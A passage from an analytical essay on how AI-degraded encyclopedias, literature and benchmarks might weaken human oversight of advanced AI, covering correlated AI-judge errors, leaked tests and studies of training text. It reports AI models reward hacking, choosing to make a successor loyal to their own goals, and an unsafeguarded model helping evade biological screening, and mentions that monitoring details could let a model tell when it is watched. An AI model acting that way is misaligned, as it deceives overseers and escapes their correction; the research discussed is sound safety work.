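Major classifications divide this harm among several headings. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that sorts risks from many published frameworks, has a subcategory called "Pollution of information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality". The name fits, but the repository places it under misinformation and defines it mainly as personalised falsehoods that trap people in separate views of the world. Invented references fit better under the neighbouring subcategory, false or misleading information. The nearest match for depletion is elsewhere in the database, under the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort.

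The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, carries particular weight because more than 100 experts contributed and 29 countries nominated advisers. It divides risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. According to *heise online's AI Safety Report 2026*, misuse includes AI-generated disinformation. A summary by the digital-policy project CADE, *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, lists fabricated information as a malfunction, and labour market disruption and risks to human autonomy as systemic risks. An invented reference would therefore count as a malfunction, while the gradual loss of Wikipedia editors would seem to fit only as another systemic risk.

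Other classifications come closer to describing this harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists "epistemic erosion" among accumulative systemic risks and attributes part of it to pressures that no person or AI system controls. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) argues that existing frameworks miss damage to institutions, and includes an "epistemic flood" in its list. Neither treats shared records as the main thing harmed, but both recognise that a society can lose knowledge without any one serious failure.

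### Is the category coherent and useful?

The category is coherent if it is defined by the shared resource being harmed, but not if it is defined by the cause of the harm. A fraudulent paper, a careless citation and a question that nobody posted have different causes, but all can make the same records less reliable. Pollution and depletion also make each other worse, so it makes sense to study them together. The category belongs within systemic risk, alongside job losses and growing dependence on AI, which can also result from systems that work properly.

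For policy, a distinct category is mainly useful for deciding what to measure. Reports of individual incidents would miss most of the damage, so someone has to sample records regularly and publish the error rates, as environmental agencies do with air quality. Kasirzadeh similarly proposes a network of bodies that watch different sectors and share data, like financial regulators looking for risks to the whole system. For shared records, this could mean tracking unsupported claims, invented references, the number of active editors and how long they take to correct errors.

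The category is less useful as the target of a single law. Requiring chatbots to be truthful would reduce pollution, but more truthful chatbots could also give people less reason to learn and share what they know, as in Acemoglu and colleagues' model. Supporting human contributors would address depletion, but it wouldn't make AI companies disclose their sources. Lawmakers therefore need separate measures for each kind of damage, and need to check that these don't undermine each other.

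### Could the harm become catastrophic?

Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a scenario set in 2040. Fake content has made it hard to tell real documents from forgeries, mass surveillance has weakened trust in governments, and AI has destabilised the economy. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, false stories worsen unrest, governments can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

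Unreliable information is only one of several weaknesses in this scenario, and the cyberattack would be a disaster even in a well-informed society. Kasirzadeh's thought experiment shows how such harms could combine, but not how likely this is or how much damage society could absorb first.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. Interconnection makes a global crisis more plausible, but an existential catastrophe would also have to be permanent, and damage to records is often reversible. Libraries keep old copies, and scientists can repeat experiments. Biomedicine also advanced for decades while laboratories used mislabelled cells.

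The comparison with climate change is also limited, because much of the carbon dioxide that people emit stays in the atmosphere for centuries, while people correct errors and new work dilutes them. In the earlier model of a growing record, the share of errors levels off unless copying keeps up with correction and dilution. Depletion matters most because it slows correction. There is no good evidence that copying has reached that rate in any major record, and *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) notes that evidence on how gradual AI risks develop is limited in general.

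Damaged records are therefore unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves, but they could do so indirectly by leading people to respond badly to a pandemic, a war or a dangerous AI system. They could also contribute to gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI takes over their roles in society. Yang and colleagues argue that humanity's ability to handle AI and other risks may depend on how well its institutions can resist this kind of damage. The error rate across a whole encyclopedia or literature is a poor measure of that danger. A few hundred unreliable papers about a new virus could do far more harm than the same number scattered across subjects that no government was about to act on.

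## Could the damage weaken human oversight of advanced AI?

Degraded records could make advanced AI harder to oversee, but there is no documented case of them leading to a wrong decision about an AI system. The best evidence concerns AI systems that check other AI systems. The checking system often makes the same mistakes as the system it checks, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks. Shared training text is only one possible cause of these shared mistakes.

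Oversight is people's ability to learn what AI systems do, judge it correctly, and correct or stop them. Suppose that a model sometimes hides bugs in the code it writes. Somebody has to notice, perhaps through a test, and others have to judge whether the evidence points to sabotage or ordinary mistakes. The company and perhaps a regulator then have to agree on what happened, and someone has to act, for instance by withdrawing the model. Damaged records could interfere with each step:

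| Step | How degraded records could interfere | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Models have already seen the test questions, or text about AI has changed their behaviour | signs of both observed; a missed danger is plausible |
| Judging | Overseers read unreliable papers, or rely on AI judges that share errors | both problems observed; a wrong safety decision is plausible |
| Agreeing | People dispute the sources that could settle a disagreement | plausible |
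| Acting | Governments delay, or people no longer have the power to enforce a decision | speculative |

### Judging safety research is already hard

People who test AI models use published research to decide what to look for and which safeguards to trust. Much of this research appears at machine-learning conferences, where some papers contain invented references. Older fields have decades of papers from before LLMs to dilute the bad ones, but most research on LLM safety is only a few years old, so its readers face something close to the error rate of new papers.

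An invented reference rarely changes a paper's conclusion, so the direct damage is probably small. A bigger concern is that experts already struggle to tell good safety research from bad. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals on questions drawn mostly from real ones. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. In each of the benchmark's 92 pairs, a confident researcher scored one proposal at least two points above the other, and an AI model has to pick the one the researcher preferred.

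Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, and the worst 41%, which is no better than chance on so few pairs. Each model's percentage could be off by about ten points. When the researchers varied how much reasoning five of the models did, only Fable 5 improved on both tasks, from 48% to 60% when comparing two proposals and from 46% to 58% when scoring them one at a time.

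Part of the gap comes from how models approached the task. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, so it must have done badly on the other 18 pairs, whose proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, although they were instructed not to.

The experts' own scores also give reason for caution, because researchers agreed with each other's preferences only 53% of the time before the discussions, and the 77% figure covers only the clearest cases. TASTE measures agreement with researchers, not whether a proposal would have worked. Finished papers may be easier to judge because they report results.

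None of this difficulty comes from polluted records, but if experts often disagree even about sound proposals, they have little time or attention left to check the research behind a proposal. Some tests of judgement also depend directly on the records. *TastyBench*, for example, measures a paper's quality by how quickly it gains citations, though its developers suspect this measure is flawed. If AI tools lead authors to cite famous researchers more often, the test will reward models for predicting which papers have famous authors.

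### AI judges that make the same mistakes

Developers often have one AI model check another's answers, because models produce far more text than people can read. The second model helps only if it catches mistakes the first one misses. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

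Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern in newer models. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The study converts this into a number of independent judges:

effective number of judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

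Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. For these three models r was 0.56, so they provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Five small models, each judging in two ways, gave ten weaker verdicts with a correlation of 0.21, equivalent to 3.5 independent judges.

Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of the overlap. If the key is wrong on a question, every judge that answers correctly will disagree with it, and their disagreement will count as a shared error. Hossain and colleagues changed up to 10% of the labels at random and found little effect on the ten-judge panel. But those judges made many mistakes of their own, so a faulty key could matter more for the frontier models.

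A majority vote among AI models corrects fewer errors when the models make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model was right on 98% of the questions. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the best judge also outperformed the whole panel. Using several models helps more when someone can check each suggestion. For example, Litvak's AI reviewers together found more planted errors than the best one did alone, because only one reviewer had to flag each error.

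AI judges also favour models that resemble them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had models mark each other's answers without an answer key. The judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). The bias remained after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. If the judge and the model have learned the same falsehood, the judge will mark it as correct.

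Shared training text is an obvious possible cause of shared errors. Kalai and colleagues note that models repeat factual errors from their training data, though later training removes some common misconceptions. A false claim that spreads through Wikipedia or the scientific literature could reach most developers' training data, but no study has isolated this effect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors across two kinds of AI judge but could not separate shared training from other causes, such as reading the instructions too literally. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, traced some apparent patterns in model errors to shared prompts and to one small model's preference for particular answer letters.

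It is also unclear whether these errors spread to people. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared forecasts by three older models on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Spiro found no sign that human forecasts had moved towards the models' after ChatGPT's launch, beyond what later outcomes could explain. But the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one Spiro estimated, and Metaculus users are unusually skilled. Less experienced forecasters may copy AI more readily.

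### Tests that models have already seen

A public benchmark is another shared record, and it works only if the models haven't seen the answers. Researchers post test questions online, other people discuss them, and developers then collect those pages as training text. A model can recall the answers without having the ability that the test is meant to measure. If it recalls every leaked answer, then

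measured score = leaked share + (1 − leaked share) × true score

Suppose a model would get 60% of new questions right. If 20% of a test's questions have leaked and the model gets all of those right, it scores 68%. The higher score would make it look more dangerous than it is if the test measures dangerous abilities, but safer than it is if the test measures safe behaviour, which is worse for oversight.

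Spiro's forecasting study shows how hard it is to measure leakage. The models were newer than many of the events, so their training data could have included the outcomes. Spiro flagged a question as probably leaked if all three models gave the correct answer with near certainty, which was true of 27% of the questions. The models' scores were much worse without these questions. But the rule removes only questions that the models answered correctly, some of which may have been easy, so the scores would have fallen even without leakage.

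Some testers keep their questions private. Baig and colleagues give TASTE only to AI safety researchers who ask for it. Sherburn (2026) doesn't publish the tasks in *TasteVal*, which tests how well models design experiments. Keeping questions private protects the scores but makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the tests are any good.

Developers can also change results after publishing them. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it first reported a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then changed it to 2% within hours, according to Fortune (2026). The announcement's figure for the previous model also changed, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had fixed the numbers to reflect its best estimate. The correction may have been right, but reporters could trace it only because an internet archive had saved the earlier versions.

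Leakage makes a benchmark less reliable without adding false material to the record, since leaked answers are usually correct. Openness, the usual safeguard, makes the problem worse.

### Text about AI can change how models behave

Training text might also affect whether a model behaves safely. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training four versions of a small language model from scratch. One was trained on ordinary web text and another on web text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles and science fiction, which showed AI systems behaving badly in one version and well in the other.

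The researchers then gave each model scenarios with two options. In one scenario, the model was designing its successor and could make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The synthetic documents described situations like some of these scenarios but not others.

| Training text | Misaligned choices on questions with matching documents | On other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
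| With documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| With documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Stories about good AI therefore had a large effect that extended to new questions, while the effect of stories about bad AI was small and didn't extend to them. The filter removed general discussion of AI as well as negative portrayals, so the lower rates in the third row may not be due to removing the negative portrayals.

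The benefit of the positive documents lasted through further training to follow instructions. With a prompt that encouraged good behaviour, the model trained on them then made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on stories about bad AI also ended up better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away.

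These models had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems, and choosing between two written options is very different from working as an agent. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a related Anthropic experiment with more realistic training. Models that learned to exploit flaws in how developers score their work, known as reward hacking, also misbehaved in other ways, unless they had been given documents that broke the association between reward hacking and bad character.

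In experiments, training text can change how a model behaves, but whether degraded records do so is speculative. The effect depended on how the text portrayed AI, not on whether it was accurate, so a true report of AI misconduct could have the same effect as an invented one. Tice and colleagues found that adding examples of AI behaving well worked much better than filtering. They still see a case for filtering out some material, such as detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, because a model could use it to work out when someone is watching.

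### Agreeing on the facts and acting on them

Even a sound test result achieves little if the people who have to act on it don't believe it. Suppose a company's board, an outside laboratory, a regulator and a court must each accept the evidence before anyone restricts a dangerous model. If each independently accepts sound evidence 95% of the time, all four accept it 81% of the time. If that rate falls to 85% for each, all four accept it only 52% of the time. These numbers are made up, and the drop would be smaller if the four bodies tended to follow each other's decisions. But a modest loss of trust at each institution could still block a decision that needs all of them.

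Disagreement over facts usually favours whoever benefits from delay. A company that opposes a rule can delay it by persuading lawmakers that the evidence is unsettled, without proving that its product is safe. In a polluted literature, it could more easily find papers to cite. But people who distrust a company's assurances may demand stricter rules. The damage could therefore plausibly weaken or strengthen regulation, and no study has measured this effect for AI.

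*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) makes the broader argument that people lose influence over governments and companies as AI replaces them as workers, taxpayers and customers, because these institutions serve people partly out of need for them in those roles. This could happen without a hostile AI system or a sudden breakthrough. Losses in one area could lead to losses in another, since whoever controls the economy can also influence politics and culture. The paper concludes that this could end in an existential catastrophe, but that regulation, international coordination and efforts to strengthen human influence could prevent it.

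Wikipedia's editors and scientific reviewers have some influence over what their societies treat as known, and they lose it if AI systems take over the work. People also need reliable information to notice that they are losing influence elsewhere. But in most versions of the gradual disempowerment argument, damage to shared records isn't the main cause. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) turns one such scenario into a flowchart in which AI displaces workers until many can't afford basic necessities, which could happen even if shared records stayed reliable.

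*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit's scenario and Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk for assuming that AI will keep progressing without interruption while society deteriorates. That assumption is questionable, because AI companies need electricity, investors and working courts. If institutions became too weak to govern AI, they might also be too weak to support its development. A partial decline could still be dangerous if it harmed oversight before it harmed the companies.

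### Do overseers depend on these records?

Overseers can learn much of what they need to know without an encyclopedia or a journal. For example, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release and found that an early version, with an outer layer of safeguards switched off, rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). SecureBio received access on 26 October and sent OpenAI its preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI responded with a version that refused every such request, and released the model on 17 November.

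*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes another direct test. The institute built a simulated company network with no deliberate way in and let the models attack it. Both models broke in, and false text on the web could not have changed that result.

This objection greatly weakens the worry about the research that overseers read, at least for dangers that somebody already knows how to test. Testers still use the literature to decide what to look for. The objection also removes most of the worry about leaked questions, since the questions in a purpose-built test can't leak until someone publishes them.

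Shared error is harder to dismiss, because overseers often use AI to mark answers and search logs. Even when a log is accurate, it may be too long for people to read, so they depend on the AI that summarises it. Public disagreement is also harder to dismiss. The Wikimedia Foundation had direct evidence of the traffic that it attributed to OpenAI's agents, but OpenAI still disputed the agents' part in the outage. Outsiders couldn't inspect either side's data, so they had to decide whom to trust.

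### Could AI improve human judgement instead?

Writers on "AI for epistemics", the use of AI to help people reason and find out what is true, argue that better tools could more than make up for the damage. AI could check sources, make forecasts and show people exactly where they disagree. Someone who asks a chatbot to examine a paper may get a more careful reading than a busy expert would give it.

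TasteVal supports this view for one part of research. In each of its eight tasks, a model designs experiments, a separate AI system runs them, and the model uses the results to plan the next ones. Sherburn compared 20 models with the best attempt at each task by any of 24 experts. The experts needed 2.3 times as much computing time as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same results (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The model also cost about a thirtieth as much per run.

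The contrast with TASTE is probably due to feedback. In TasteVal, a bad idea leads to a bad result, and the model can try something else. TASTE provides no such feedback, because its only standard is what experienced researchers prefer. AI is therefore likely to help most where its work can be tested or checked by computer, as with formal proofs, and least with questions such as whether a safety plan would work on a future system. People also can't hand over the whole job yet. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

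If AI does improve people's judgement, the worry about bad papers largely disappears, since software could check the sources and point out weak arguments. Rival groups that trusted the same tools might also resolve disagreements more easily. But errors shared across tools would matter more, because a regulator, a journalist and a company that each ask a different chatbot may mistake what is little more than one opinion for three independent ones.

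Mixing different kinds of judge may help. Hossain and colleagues found that six frontier models provided as much evidence as 1.9 independent judges would, and that adding five weaker models, which made different mistakes, raised this to 3.8. Even so, a majority vote of the three most accurate frontier models was slightly more accurate than that of the mixed panel (93% against 92%). People who know the subject might be a better addition, if they form their own view before they see the AI's.

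### Would rapid progress make slow damage irrelevant?

AI may become dangerous long before shared records decay much. On TasteVal, the computing advantage of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The acceleration is uncertain, because the models' final scores show no such change. But even doubling every 14 months is fast compared with the decay of a large record. In the earlier model of a growing record, doubling the supply of new errors barely changed the overall share of errors in the first year.

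If the decisive period is only a few years away, the most gradual forms of damage matter least. A drop in new Wikipedia volunteers, for example, would hardly affect how governments handle a dangerous model in 2028. A slow loss of human influence would also have little time to develop, though rapid automation could speed it up.

This objection doesn't apply to shared error and leaked tests, which can affect the next model as soon as developers train it. It applies only partly to the worry about research, because safety papers are so recent. Rapid progress also leaves less time to repair mistakes. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that has funded work on AI evaluations, quotes the *International AI Safety Report 2025* as warning that companies deploy models "faster than their risks can be evaluated". SecureBio had 18 days between receiving access to GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its final report.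 On that schedule, testers would lose a ninth of their time if an unreliable paper or a misleading AI judge set them back two days.
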